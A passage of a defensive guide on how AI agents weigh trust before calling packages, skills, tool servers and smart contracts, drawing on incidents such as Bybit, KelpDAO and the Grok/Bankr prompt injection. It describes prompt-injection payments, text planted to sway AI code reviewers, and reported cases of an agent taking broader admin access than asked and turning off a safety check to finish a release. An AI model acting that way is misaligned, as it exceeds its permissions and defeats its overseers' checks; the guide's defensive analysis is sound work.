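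The verifier signed the false message with its genuine key, so the contract found the signature valid and released the tokens. OpenZeppelin points out that the contracts ran exactly as written.

Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) reports that the bridge required only one verifier, with no optional ones, and that the contract had $1.07 billion in reserves. Both facts were public, so an agent could have checked them before buying rsETH or accepting it as collateral. According to LayerZero, an account with a single key could change the verifier setting.

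DefAInt reports in *Dune Analytics Reveals 47% of LayerZero OApps Use Minimal DVN Security* that nearly half of the 2,665 applications built on LayerZero, about 1,250, also relied on one verifier. LayerZero says the attack affected only KelpDAO, so having one verifier was a poor predictor of an attack that month. But it did indicate how much a single break-in could cost, which was a good reason not to keep a large sum in rsETH.

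LayerZero and KelpDAO disagree about who chose the single-verifier setting. LayerZero says that KelpDAO's bridge used to require two verifiers and that its owner reduced this to one. KelpDAO replies that one verifier was LayerZero's documented default and that LayerZero had approved it, according to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. Both accounts could be true. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* reports that LayerZero admitted in May that it had been wrong to let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions.

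If LayerZero is right about the earlier setting, an agent that checked the bridge before the change would have found two verifiers and might have relied on that result for months. Settings can also change without the application's owner doing anything. According to LayerZero's *Production DVN Configuration*, an application that doesn't set how many blocks a verifier must wait for follows LayerZero's default, which "can change without notice".

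LayerZero no longer lets its verifier be the only one on a bridge, but an application can still rely on another company's verifier alone. Two verifiers are less useful if the same company runs both or if both get their information from the same nodes.

The theft also affected people who had never used the bridge. The attackers used most of the rsETH as collateral on the lending protocol Aave and borrowed ether against it. Deloitte Tohmatsu reports that Aave's lending pools were left with as little as $20 worth of ether, so lenders who wanted to withdraw had to wait. An agent that lends on Aave therefore depends on the bridges behind the tokens that Aave accepts as collateral.

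Agents, too, get their blockchain data from nodes, usually ones that a company runs. The altered nodes at LayerZero returned correct data to the company's own monitoring tools and false data to the verifier. Before a large deposit, an agent should send the same queries to nodes from at least two unrelated companies and stop if the results differ.

### Skills and tool servers that change after approval

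A skill's listing in a marketplace can stay the same while its contents change. In July 2026, somebody copied a set of skills for Paperclip, an AI tool, and published them on the registry skills.sh under a publisher name similar to the original's. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the copies were still clean on July 5, when one already showed 2,264 installs. On July 11, the publisher added setup instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole login credentials.

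The skills were eighth on the registry's trending list that day. By August 2, when skills.sh and GitHub removed them, the family had more than 1.7 million recorded installs. The number of victims is unknown, because one user can install several skills and some of the installs came before the change. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still had to delete their own copies.

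An agent that read the skills on July 5 would have found nothing harmful in them. It might have been suspicious of the publisher, who had registered the lookalike name only three days earlier. A review after July 11 could also have missed the new instructions, because they were in a secondary file that an agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip.

The same person published two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Researchers found one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills lasted three weeks. Zenity Labs doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that companies have scanned packages for years, whereas a harmful skill can consist of ordinary English sentences.

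A tool server called postmark-mcp changed in a similar way in 2025. It was an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Earlier releases worked as advertised, but a later one secretly copied outgoing emails to an address that the author controlled. A user who approved the server after watching it send a few emails correctly would have had no reason to expect this.

The harness can protect the user from such a release by running an exact version of the package. Kapner and colleagues found many setups without a fixed version. They note that the installer may use a saved copy for a while, so a new release can take effect long after it is published.

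Tool descriptions can change separately from the code, because the harness often fetches them again at the start of each session. A server could describe a function as "look up an order" when the user approves the server, and a week later add an instruction to include the customer's password in each request. Asking for approval only once would not catch this change.

The harness can save a hash of each function's name, description and arguments when the user approves it, then ask for approval again if the hash changes. This detects changes to those details but not to what the server does when the function is called. Pinning the package version prevents most changes in behavior for a program on the user's machine, but the caller has no equivalent safeguard for a remote server.

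### What stands in for inspection of a remote service

An agent that calls a remote API can't examine the code that runs on the server, even if the operator publishes source code, so it has to rely on indirect evidence. Many services let callers request a version by number or date, which helps avoid accidental breakage, but the operator still decides what code runs under that version label.

A SOC 2 report or similar review shows that outsiders examined some of the company's procedures. Deloitte Tohmatsu advises customers to check what the review covered and excluded, when it took place, who did it and whether the company fixed the problems. Even a procedure that works as intended can fail to stop an attacker. LayerZero required staff to give a second proof of identity when logging in, and the rule was in force when attackers broke in, but they used the keys of a session that a developer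 had already opened.

A service contract can require the operator to announce changes, keep records and pay compensation. This gives the operator a reason to be careful, but the customer may not discover a breach until long afterwards, and many contracts cap compensation well below the possible loss. Users of DeFi protocols may have no such contract, and Deloitte Tohmatsu warns that they can bear the full risk.

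The operator can **sign each response** with a private key, so the caller can check who sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way. This is useful when another company relays the response. Hacken describes an April 2026 study of services that pass messages between agents and models, in which some inserted malicious instructions into the agents' tool calls. A signature from the model's provider would have exposed the change if the harness had checked it. But a signature doesn't show that a response is true. KelpDAO lost $292 million because of a false message that had a valid signature.

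Some processors support hardware attestation, which means they can hash a program as they load it and sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the operator publishes the source and the build is reproducible, the caller can build the program, hash it and check that the result matches the signed hash. This is the closest equivalent to source verification for a remote service, but few services offer it, and the caller has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

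The hash also normally describes the program only as it was when it started. LayerZero says the attackers altered its nodes' program in memory while it was running, but OpenZeppelin says they replaced the node software. A hash computed when the program started could have revealed the replacement, but would probably have missed a later change in memory.

If several unrelated companies offer the same information, comparing their answers may be more useful than any of these. An agent can do this for exchange rates or blockchain data, but not for a shop's list of late orders, which only the shop has.

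### What pinning can prevent

Pinning means fixing an exact version by its hash, so that the harness rejects anything else. A version label is weaker because the owner of a project on GitHub, for example, can move a label such as "v4" to different code, but can't produce different code with the same hash. The table shows which changes pinning prevents.

| What changes | Does pinning prevent it? |
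|---|---|
| A package's developers publish a new release | Yes |
| A dependency of that package gets a new release | Only if a lockfile also pins the dependency |
| A publisher edits a skill | Yes, if the harness keeps using its own copy |
| A skill downloads a program each time it runs | Only if the harness also checks that program's hash |
| A tool server on the user's machine gets new code | Yes, if the harness pins the package and its dependencies |
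| An administrator upgrades a contract or changes its settings | No, but the agent can see the change |
| An operator changes the code behind a remote service | No, and the agent may never know |

The Paperclip copies show the difference between the third and fourth rows. A harness that saved the skills on July 5 and kept using that copy would have avoided the malicious instructions. If it had saved them on July 12, the text would have stayed the same, but the publisher could still have changed the program that the agent would download by following the text.

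Pinning a version also keeps its flaws, so the harness still needs regular checks for security fixes. Each newly pinned version should go through the same checks as the old one.

For a contract, the harness can similarly record the logic contract's address, the signers, the threshold, the delay and other important settings when the agent checks them. It can then compare these values with the current ones before each call and stop if any have changed. An upgrade could still happen in the few seconds between the comparison and the call. Deposited money is exposed to such changes until the user withdraws it, so the harness has to keep repeating the comparison until then.

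## What an agent can test for itself

Most of the evidence described so far comes from other people, such as auditors, earlier users and the developers. An agent can also gather its own evidence just before a call, about the exact version it will use. It can read the code, run it in isolation or, for a smart contract, simulate the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state. Each of these tests is better at finding problems than at ruling them out.

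### Reading a contract

The model should read the files that will run. For a contract, that means the verified source at its address and at the address of any logic contract it delegates to. The model should then list suspected problems, ideally each with a line number and a reason that someone can check. The list's usefulness depends on how many flaws the model misses and how many it reports that don't exist.

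Automated security tools had a poor record before language models. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them on contracts from 127 real attacks that had cost $2.3 billion. The tools could have prevented 11 of the attacks, all involving reentrancy, in which an outside caller re-enters a contract before it finishes updating its records. Most of the other attacks relied on things the tools didn't look for, such as missing checks in the contract's own logic or manipulated prices.

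Language models can look for a wider range of flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, a test with 120 serious flaws from 40 code repositories that people had already reviewed in competitions. An agent reads a repository and writes an audit report, and another model checks which known flaws the report identifies. The best agent in the original test found 45.6% of the flaws.

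*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the test with 26 combinations of model, harness and settings. Some models might have seen these flaws in training, so the study added 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, too late to be in any model's training data. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | EVMbench flaws found | Flaws found in newer real attacks |
|---|---|---|
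| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 59.1% |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 42.9% |

The models' ranking changes between the columns, and most results come from a single run, so small differences mean little. The results are more consistent about which flaws are hard to find. All or nearly all of the agents found the flaw in six of the 22 attacks, and none found it in four others. The easy flaws were typically clear mistakes within one function, while the hard ones tended to involve several contracts, or assumptions about another protocol. In one EVMbench repository, all 26 combinations missed both flaws, and Opus 4.6 reported that the faulty part was secure.

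OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the benchmark's "high severity" flaws were ones nobody could exploit in practice. Removing four would hardly change the top score, which would be between 45.7% and 49.1%, depending on how many of them Opus had reported. Specialised tools can do better than a general model. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) gives 67% for the company's own tool, against 47% for Claude Opus. All of the models in the table are several releases old. Hornby found the Zcash flaw with a later model, which suggests that current models find more.

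EVMbench doesn't count false alarms, so an agent could report every flaw it could think of without lowering its score. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) tested 15 models on pairs of nearly identical contracts, where only one in each pair had the flaw. The models often raised false alarms because they relied on the names in the code rather than on what it did. The paper also describes an earlier study in which asking about one type of flaw at a time greatly reduced false alarms.

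zkSecurity says it is easy to show that an AI auditing tool produces findings and much harder to show that they are valid. Its own tool found real flaws in several cryptographic libraries but missed others that the firm found later.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 contracts have a serious flaw, and a model flags 65% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound contracts. (Only the 65% comes from a real test.) The model flags 210 contracts, of which 130 (62%) are flawed, and passes 790, of which 70 (8.9%) are flawed. A flag is a good reason to stop and look, but a clean report only cuts the risk from 20% to 8.9%.

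### Reading a package

For a package, the model should read the archive that the agent would install, along with its dependencies. Looking for malice is different from looking for mistakes, because malicious code is written on purpose and often does something recognisable, such as collecting passwords.

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 103 Python files, 10 of them malicious, using various prompts and settings. The model missed more than half of the malicious files in only 1.6% of the configurations, but in 51% of them, more than half of the files it flagged were harmless.

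GPT-4.1, the only commercial model, made almost no mistakes. The others were open models, several of them small enough to run on a laptop. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the average score from 0.74 to 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines misses and false alarms. An agent's developers should therefore test the exact model and prompt they plan to use. The test included only 10 malicious files, and the harmless packages had at most 260 lines, so even a perfect score is modest evidence about large packages.

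A model may also recognise old malware because its training data described it. *MalTotal* (2026) tested for this with 260 malicious packages that appeared after January 2025, when both models in that comparison had already been released. Its detector still performed strongly.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if malware is rare. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 100,000 packages are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

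| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Passed | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |

If 100 of 100,000 packages are malicious, a test that flags 95% of malicious packages and 2% of harmless ones will flag 95 malicious packages and 1,998 harmless ones. Only 4.5% of the flagged packages are therefore malicious. A flag still raises the chance that a package is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 20,000.

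The result depends on where the package came from. Among packages from unsolicited messages, perhaps 1 in 10 is malicious. About 84% of the packages the same detector flagged would then be malicious, as would about 1 in 177 of the packages it passed.

Tests of detectors often contain a far higher share of malware than a registry does. Ryan and colleagues used about nine harmless files for each malicious one, but they estimate that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for each malicious one. If a detector flagged all 10 malicious files in their test and 10 of the 93 harmless ones, half of its flags would be correct. With the same error rates at 73 to 1, about 11% of its flags would be correct. Even 11% is probably too high for packages an agent could install today, because the estimate counts recorded malware that PyPI may since have removed.

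An agent should hold off on installing a flagged package, without concluding that its author is a criminal. It should look at the lines of code that triggered the flag and ask whether the package's purpose explains them. A backup tool has a good reason to read every file in a folder, but a date formatter doesn't. The agent can also compare the release with the previous one. If it can't find an innocent explanation, it can pick another package or ask the user.

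Refusing every flagged package isn't practical for a whole project. The average npm package in Arafat's study had 84 dependencies. If all 84 were harmless and the detector wrongly flagged 2% of harmless packages independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 82%.

A second model can help sort the flagged packages. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would also flag about 90 of the 95 malicious packages but only about 40 of the 1,998 harmless ones. Packages with two flags would then be malicious about 69% of the time. Real models learn from similar data and probably share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. The agent shouldn't clear a flagged package just because the second model passed it, since about five of the packages passed this way would be malicious even if the models' mistakes were independent.

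A package that passes needs the other checks too, because the 95% detection rate applies only to malware like the samples in the test, and an attacker can try a package on popular models before publishing it. The agent should still observe the cooldown and keep credentials away from code that doesn't need them.

Bagmar and Saraf found that a model may recognise a bad package only when asked to check, so the harness has to start the review before installation.

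### Text meant to sway an AI reviewer

Comments and documentation can contain text aimed at a model that reviews the code. The Hacker News (2025) reports on a malicious npm package, downloaded 18,988 times, that contained a message telling AI models the code was legitimate and tested. Other text is meant to prevent a review altogether. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) discusses an example.

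Wes (2026), in *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer*, says nobody knows how often text in a malicious package has changed a real decision about a dependency.

The size of the effect varies between experiments. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) added misleading comments to 100 short pieces of flawed code and gave them to eight models. Detection rates changed by −5 to +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Thornton wrote the samples, and ordinary analysis tools could detect all the flaws, so the models may have been able to find them without relying much on the comments.

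Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) found a larger effect with real malicious or abusive scripts. The company added text addressed to AI reviewers to 100 such scripts and tested seven models on them. In the worst case, average detection fell from 67% to 53%, though large amounts of the text made some models more suspicious. Script size affected detection more than the added text did. Models caught nearly all of the small malicious scripts but only 12% to 18% of the largest, which had a few harmful lines among thousands of ordinary ones. An agent should therefore have the model read a large file in parts, and give little weight to a pass if the model read the whole file at once.

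Text can sway a reviewer even if nobody wrote it to deceive. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed eight models the same code with either reassuring or alarming information around it. The models' verdicts shifted between the two versions by an average of 33% when the task description changed, 24% when an earlier verdict on the code changed, and 18% when the code author's reputation changed. The alarming versions made models more willing to flag code but no better at telling flawed code from sound code.

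False reassurance seems to do more damage than false alarms. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool, some of them false. False notes that a missing safety check was present reduced detection of real flaws by as much as 19 percentage points. Accuracy never fell significantly when the notes wrongly reported an existing check as missing, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

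An agent that has just read a favourable audit report should therefore not mention it to the model reviewing the code. Instructions to be sceptical didn't reliably help in Liu and Gao's tests. Checking each claim against the code in a separate request worked better, recovering 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

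Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the review, but in Thornton's test this made weaker models miss more flaws, because honest comments had helped them. An agent can review the code with and without comments and look into any difference between the results. The reviewing model should have no credentials and no tools that change anything, so that a planted instruction can do little besides affect the verdict. If the model refuses to answer or returns something the harness can't interpret, the harness should treat the package as unreviewed. Some models in Cloudflare's test stopped giving usable answers when a script contained very large amounts of this text.

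### Running code in isolation

Running a package shows what it does, including anything the agent misunderstood when reading the code. The agent needs some sample data, a small version of the task, and a disposable machine with no real credentials or private files. To test the spreadsheet package from the earlier example, it could install the exact release, export a made-up table and open the result.

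The harness records which files the package opens, which programs it starts and which servers it tries to contact. A spreadsheet exporter doesn't need to look for login keys or contact an unfamiliar server. The agent also finds out whether the package does its job. The package might attack the machine it runs on, so a separate virtual machine is safer than a container, which shares the core of the host's operating system.

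A harmless trial shows only what the code did under those conditions. It could behave differently later for several reasons:

- The trial may not have used the harmful function. Installing indexed-btree without using it, for example, would have missed code that ran only in use.
- The code may wait for a certain date, or check what kind of machine it is on.
- It may download instructions from a server that its publisher can change after the trial.
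- The trial machine may have had nothing worth stealing.

According to Wes, Amazon has found packages whose behaviour depends on outside resources that can change, and Microsoft has reported 33 packages that collected information about the machines they ran on. Reading the code doesn't reliably reveal what testing misses. When Ryan and colleagues asked models to identify malicious behaviours, the models missed 77% of the cases where harmful code ran only under certain conditions.

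Repeating the trial can still miss rare or delayed harm. If a package causes harm in a random 2% of runs, ten trials will show nothing 82% of the time. Even 100 clean trials are compatible with harm in up to about 3% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeating the same trial in February also won't catch a package that starts stealing passwords in March.

Varying the conditions is more useful. The agent can run the package with the clock set forward, with fake credentials in the usual places, and with and without internet access. Blocking the internet makes the trial safer but can also hide what the package would have done with a connection. Any use of the fake credentials would be strong evidence of malice.

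The agent can also keep the restrictions in place after the trial. A package that exports spreadsheets can do its work without internet access or login keys, and without internet access it can't send the user's data anywhere, even if the trial missed something. If the agent moves the package to a machine full of credentials because the trial went well, the package will run under conditions the agent didn't test.

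An agent can't isolate a remote service. It can send the service made-up data and check the answers, but the operator can treat later requests differently.

### Simulating a transaction

A blockchain is unusually easy to copy because, as Peng and colleagues explain, every node computes the same result from the same starting state and transactions. An agent can therefore copy the real blockchain's state, including the contract's code and balances, and try its transaction on the copy without spending anything.

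The harness supplies the complete transaction, with the sender, contract, function, arguments and amount. The simulation shows whether the transaction succeeds and which balances, permissions and settings change. The agent then compares these effects with the user's request. A deposit of $5,000 should reduce the wallet's balance by $5,000 plus a fee and create a record of the deposit. If other tokens leave the wallet too, the agent shouldn't send the transaction.

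Checking balances alone isn't enough. An unlimited token approval moves no tokens, and neither does a transaction that gives somebody else control of the wallet, so a simulation that lists only transfers makes both look harmless.

The simulation is accurate for the state it started from, but that state can change before the transaction executes. Other people's transactions may come first, prices may move, and an administrator may upgrade the contract. Suppose an agent wants to swap 5,000 units of one dollar token for another, and the simulation returns 4,990. If a large trade executes first, the agent might receive only 4,700.

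The agent can guard against this in the transaction, because most exchange contracts let the caller set a minimum amount to receive and a deadline. With a minimum of 4,975, the swap in this example would fail, and the agent would lose only the network fee. The agent can use the simulation to choose a sensible minimum, which the contract then enforces. It should also simulate again immediately before sending, since an hour-old result may be out of date.

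An agent that plans to deposit money should simulate the withdrawal as well. It can make the deposit on the copy, move the clock forward a month and try to take the money out. This would reveal an unexpected fee, a lock-up period or a withdrawal function that doesn't work, but not a future change to the contract. At Kokomo Finance, a simulated withdrawal could have worked on the day of the deposit, because the developers restricted withdrawals later.

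### Bybit and the transaction that nobody meant to sign

A simulation is useful only if it runs the same transaction the wallet will sign. On February 21, 2025, staff at the exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer of ether from an offline wallet to one in daily use. The offline wallet was a multi-signature contract, and the signers were using the website of Safe, which makes the wallet software.

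Attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the website's code. The page showed the signers the transfer they expected, but their hardware signing devices received a different transaction, which replaced the wallet's logic contract. The devices displayed it in a form people can hardly read. Once enough people had signed, the attackers controlled the wallet and took about $1.4 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

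Investigators found that the altered code acted only on particular wallets, including Bybit's, so almost anyone else who tested the website would have seen it work normally.

Simulating the transfer shown on the screen would also have looked fine. Simulating the data that the devices received would have shown that no ether moved and that the wallet had a new logic contract. Either result should have stopped the signing. The simulation would have had to run outside Safe's website, because attackers who could alter the description on the page could also have altered a simulation there.

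An agent has the same problem if it gets a ready-made transaction from a website, a tool server or another agent, and relies on the summary that comes with it. The harness should make an independent check before signing:

1. It takes the exact data that the wallet is about to sign.
2. It decodes the data with software from a different source than the software that prepared it, using the contract's verified source to identify the function and arguments. If the transaction contains another call inside it, as multi-signature transactions usually do, the harness decodes that too.
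3. It compares the network, addresses, function and amounts with what the user asked for, and looks for changes to permissions or code.
4. It simulates the same data and compares the effects.
5. It passes that data to the wallet and starts again if anything has changed.

Ordinary software should do the decoding and comparison, because a misleading label could fool a model. If a person has to approve the transaction, the harness should show them the decoded data rather than the model's description of it. If the harness can't decode all of the data, it shouldn't sign the transaction.

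## When to call, limit the call, ask or refuse

Even after every check, the agent usually has to decide on a call with incomplete evidence. Refusing can also harm the user, who may miss out on interest on a deposit or be left with an old release that has a known flaw. A reasonable starting rule is to make a call only if its expected benefit is greater than the chance of a loss multiplied by the value of everything the call can reach.

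### One deposit, two approvals

Suppose a user holds $100,000 of a token and wants to lend $10,000 of it for a month, which will earn $50. The agent estimates a 1% chance per year that the contract fails completely, or about 0.083% for one month.

If the agent approves exactly $10,000, the user can lose only the deposit. The expected loss is about $8, so the deposit is worth making. If the agent instead gives the same contract an unlimited approval, on the same evidence, whoever takes control of the contract can also take the $90,000 still in the wallet. The expected loss is then about $83, which is more than the user stands to earn.

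The deposit breaks even at a 6% yearly chance of failure with the exact approval, but at 0.6% with the unlimited one, and few agents could show that a contract is that safe. If the user withdraws the deposit after a month and nobody cancels the unlimited approval, the wallet earns nothing but still faces an expected loss of about $83 a month.

An agent can use the same arithmetic to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose more checks would cost $5 in model use and halve the chance of failure. They would reduce the expected loss by about $4 if only the deposit is at risk and by about $42 if the whole wallet is. Limiting the approval reduces the expected loss by $75 and requires changing one number in the transaction.

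The 1% is an assumption, and it is probably too low for a new protocol. Landsman and colleagues found a hack rate of about 4% over a protocol's first six months, or roughly 0.67% a month. If each hack took the whole deposit, the expected loss on $10,000 would be about $67, so the agent should turn down the $50 even with an exact approval.

### Where the comparison fails

Often nobody knows the probability. An agent might be sure only that the yearly chance of failure is between 0.2% and 5%. With an exact approval, the expected loss is between $2 and $42, so the deposit is worth making anywhere in that range. With an unlimited approval, the expected loss is between $17 and $417, and the agent can't tell whether the deposit is worth making. Limiting what a call can reach therefore helps most when the evidence is poor.

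The probability that code is malicious may also depend on the agent calling it. An attacker who knows which checks a popular harness runs can build code that passes them, and attackers put more effort into stealing from a large wallet than a small one.

An agent should count losses to other people as well as to its user. When a maintainer's agent installs a bad package, the maintainer saves a few minutes of work, but the harm can spread to everyone who uses the maintainer's own packages, as it did from keyv to more than 430 other packages. Even if the call still seems worth making, the user may have no right to take that risk with customers' data, and the agent should ask somebody who has that right.

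An agent also needs a limit on the largest possible loss, as well as a favourable average, because no return on other calls makes up for ruining the user. If an agent makes 1,000 calls, each with a good expected return but a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything the user owns, the chance that at least one of them ruins the user is 63%.

### Limiting what a call can reach

Most calls deserve something between full trust and refusal. The table shows the main measures.

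| Measure | What it limits | What is still at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for the exact amount | The tokens a contract can take | The deposit, and any part of the approval left unused |
| A separate wallet for the agent | Everything the agent can sign away | That wallet's balance |
| A narrow credential, such as read-only access | What a service lets the agent do | Whatever the credential can read |
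| Isolation | The files and servers that code can reach | Whatever the task itself needs |
| A substitute | Contact with the doubtful code | Flaws in the substitute |
| Waiting | Exposure to bad releases that others soon catch | Malware that stays hidden |
| Asking a person | Risks the user wouldn't accept | The person's own mistakes |

A separate wallet limits the loss if the agent makes a mistake with an approval. If the wallet holds $10,000, an unlimited approval can lose that $10,000 but not funds held elsewhere. ThreatCluster's *MetaMask Launches AI Agent Wallet with Enhanced Security Controls* describes a product of this kind, which started with 200 users. The user sets the agent's spending limits, and the wallet simulates transactions.

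Narrow credentials are less common than they should be. Kapner and colleagues found that 15.4% of the agent setups they examined named a tool-server package without a fixed version or approved a broad class of commands in advance. They suggest comparing each permission with the task and narrowing it where a more specific command would do. An agent may also ask for more access than it needs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in one incident inside the company, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped it.

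Often the best substitute is something the project already has. Singla and colleagues counted dependency changes made by agents and found that 45% were additions, but their data doesn't show how many of those the projects needed. Their proposed benchmark would reward an agent for fixing a date-parsing bug with a library already in the project, and penalise it for adding another one. Writing the code from scratch isn't always safer. In one planned task, the agent has to verify a cryptographic signature, and the benchmark would score an established library as correct and a home-made method as unsafe.

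### The trading bot's open approvals

Jaredfromsubway.eth is an Ethereum trading bot known for profiting at other people's expense by trading just before and after their transactions. Like an AI agent, it has to decide whether to call contracts that strangers wrote. On June 20, 2026, an attacker took about $7.5 million from it, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026).

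Over several weeks, the attacker had set up counterfeit tokens and trading pools that looked profitable. The bot made real profits on small trades, each of which used up the approval the bot had given. Larger trades left the approvals open, and the attacker later used them all in a single transaction. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* calls these leftover approvals the core issue.

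An independent developer found that the bot had left open 16 approvals of about 92 WETH (a token version of ether) each, rather than one unlimited approval. Together they match the 1,474.58 WETH that the attacker took. A harness should therefore limit the total of all open approvals, as well as the size of each one. It can also set up a trade so that the whole transaction fails if any approval is still open at the end.

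Successful small trades were misleading evidence because the attacker had designed them to succeed. Trying a contract with $50 can reveal honest mistakes, but it reveals little about whether an attacker is waiting for a $50,000 trade. Simulating the large trade would have been a better test, provided the simulation listed permissions as well as balances.

Some accounts of this theft put the loss at $15 million. Hacken attributes that figure to the bot's operator and counts it in its quarterly total, though it also gives the verified figure of $7.5 million. But The Block reports that the claim came from an X account that has changed its username eight times and probably belongs to an impersonator. The real operator hasn't made a verified statement, and no security firm has traced more than $7.5 million in losses.

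### Grok's reply and Bankr's payment

Bankr's bot carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in ordinary language, including in posts on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. On May 4, 2026, the bot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives their value at the time as about $174,000, while OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

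CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the stranger first gave the wallet a digital membership token, which expanded what the wallet could do. A post on X then gave Grok an encoded message. Grok decoded it in a public reply, and Bankr's bot treated the reply as a payment order.

Grok had only decoded some text, which is an ordinary request for a chatbot, and nothing in the reports suggests that it considered whether a payment was wise. Bankr made the more serious mistake, because its bot accepted a reply on X as authority to spend. A gift from a stranger should also never have expanded the wallet's permissions. A harness can guard against this by recording a wallet's permissions and stopping if they change without the owner's approval.

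According to CryptoSlate, a spending limit, a list of approved recipients or confirmation by a person would have changed the outcome. A limit of $500 a day, for example, would have cut the loss to $500. Bankr's documentation describes several such controls, but Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet. If nobody manages a wallet, nobody will turn on optional protections, so the limits should be on by default.

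An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok, but the developers lost that rule when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stronger version of the rule and a setting that stops the agent from acting on replies. Hacken recommends reviewing every new prompt, model version or tool description as carefully as a change to the code. Sending the rewritten agent a test payment order from Grok would have shown that the rule was missing.

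Hacken says the stranger returned the tokens in full. Bankr's founder said 80% had come back and the rest was under discussion with DRB's community. A group representing that community said the stranger offered the 80% only after people had found out his personal details. Either way, the recovery depended on the stranger's cooperation, so it is not evidence that the system was safe.

### Grounds for refusal

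Some findings justify refusing a call until something changes. The table connects each one to a case where it mattered.

| Reason to refuse | Recorded case | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources disagree about what the code is | The altered Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace | The publisher confirms which copy is genuine |
| The code doesn't match its source, and nobody can explain the difference | The XZ backdoor, activated by a script found only in the release archives | A rebuild from the repository, or an explanation the agent can check |
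| A small task requires unlimited authority | The trading bot's open approvals, a milder form of the same problem | A limit on the amount and the total |
| One key, or a few people acting at once, can take everything | Wasabi Protocol and Drift | An enforced delay, or a much smaller deposit |
| The harness can't decode the whole transaction | Bybit | A readable version from independent software |
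| The order came from text the agent read, not from the user | Bankr and Grok | The user confirms it |
| Instructions tell the agent to skip a check or avoid the usual installer | The Paperclip skills, which told agents to download and run a program | The agent completes the check |

Pressure to skip a check can also come from the agent's own task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case where a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that turned the check off. The agent did this to finish its task, not because anyone had attacked it.

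Some warning signs, such as a missing provenance record or a flag from a malware detector, are reasons to look further or limit the call, but they are too common in sound software to justify a refusal by themselves.

### What to tell the user

When an agent refuses a call, it should give the user enough information to disagree, including the exact call, the check that failed and the evidence. It should also explain what it has already done, because a half-finished task can leave an approval open or a package installed. The user also needs to know what would change the agent's decision and whether there is an alternative.

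For the deposit, the agent might write: "I haven't deposited the $10,000. The contract's code has changed since its March audit, and one key is enough to change it again without notice. I've signed nothing, and no approval is open. I can wait for a new audit, or deposit $500 if you're willing to lose it."

When an agent refuses a call, it shouldn't accuse the developers of theft, since it knows only that the code changed. It should also say whether a fixed rule, the model's judgement or missing information caused the refusal. A user can correct a rule that is too strict or supply a missing address, but arguing with the model won't help if the harness blocked the call.

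If the agent finds another way to do the task, it should mention that too. A user who asked for one package and got another may need to know why, especially if the replacement is less well maintained.

### Leaving the decision to a person

People disagree about whether the user, a model, or fixed rules in the harness should have the final say. Users who see many permission requests soon approve them out of habit, so asking them is less safe than it seems. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

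Anthropic tested this more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automatic check that uses another model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so in this test human approval stopped almost no additional commands.

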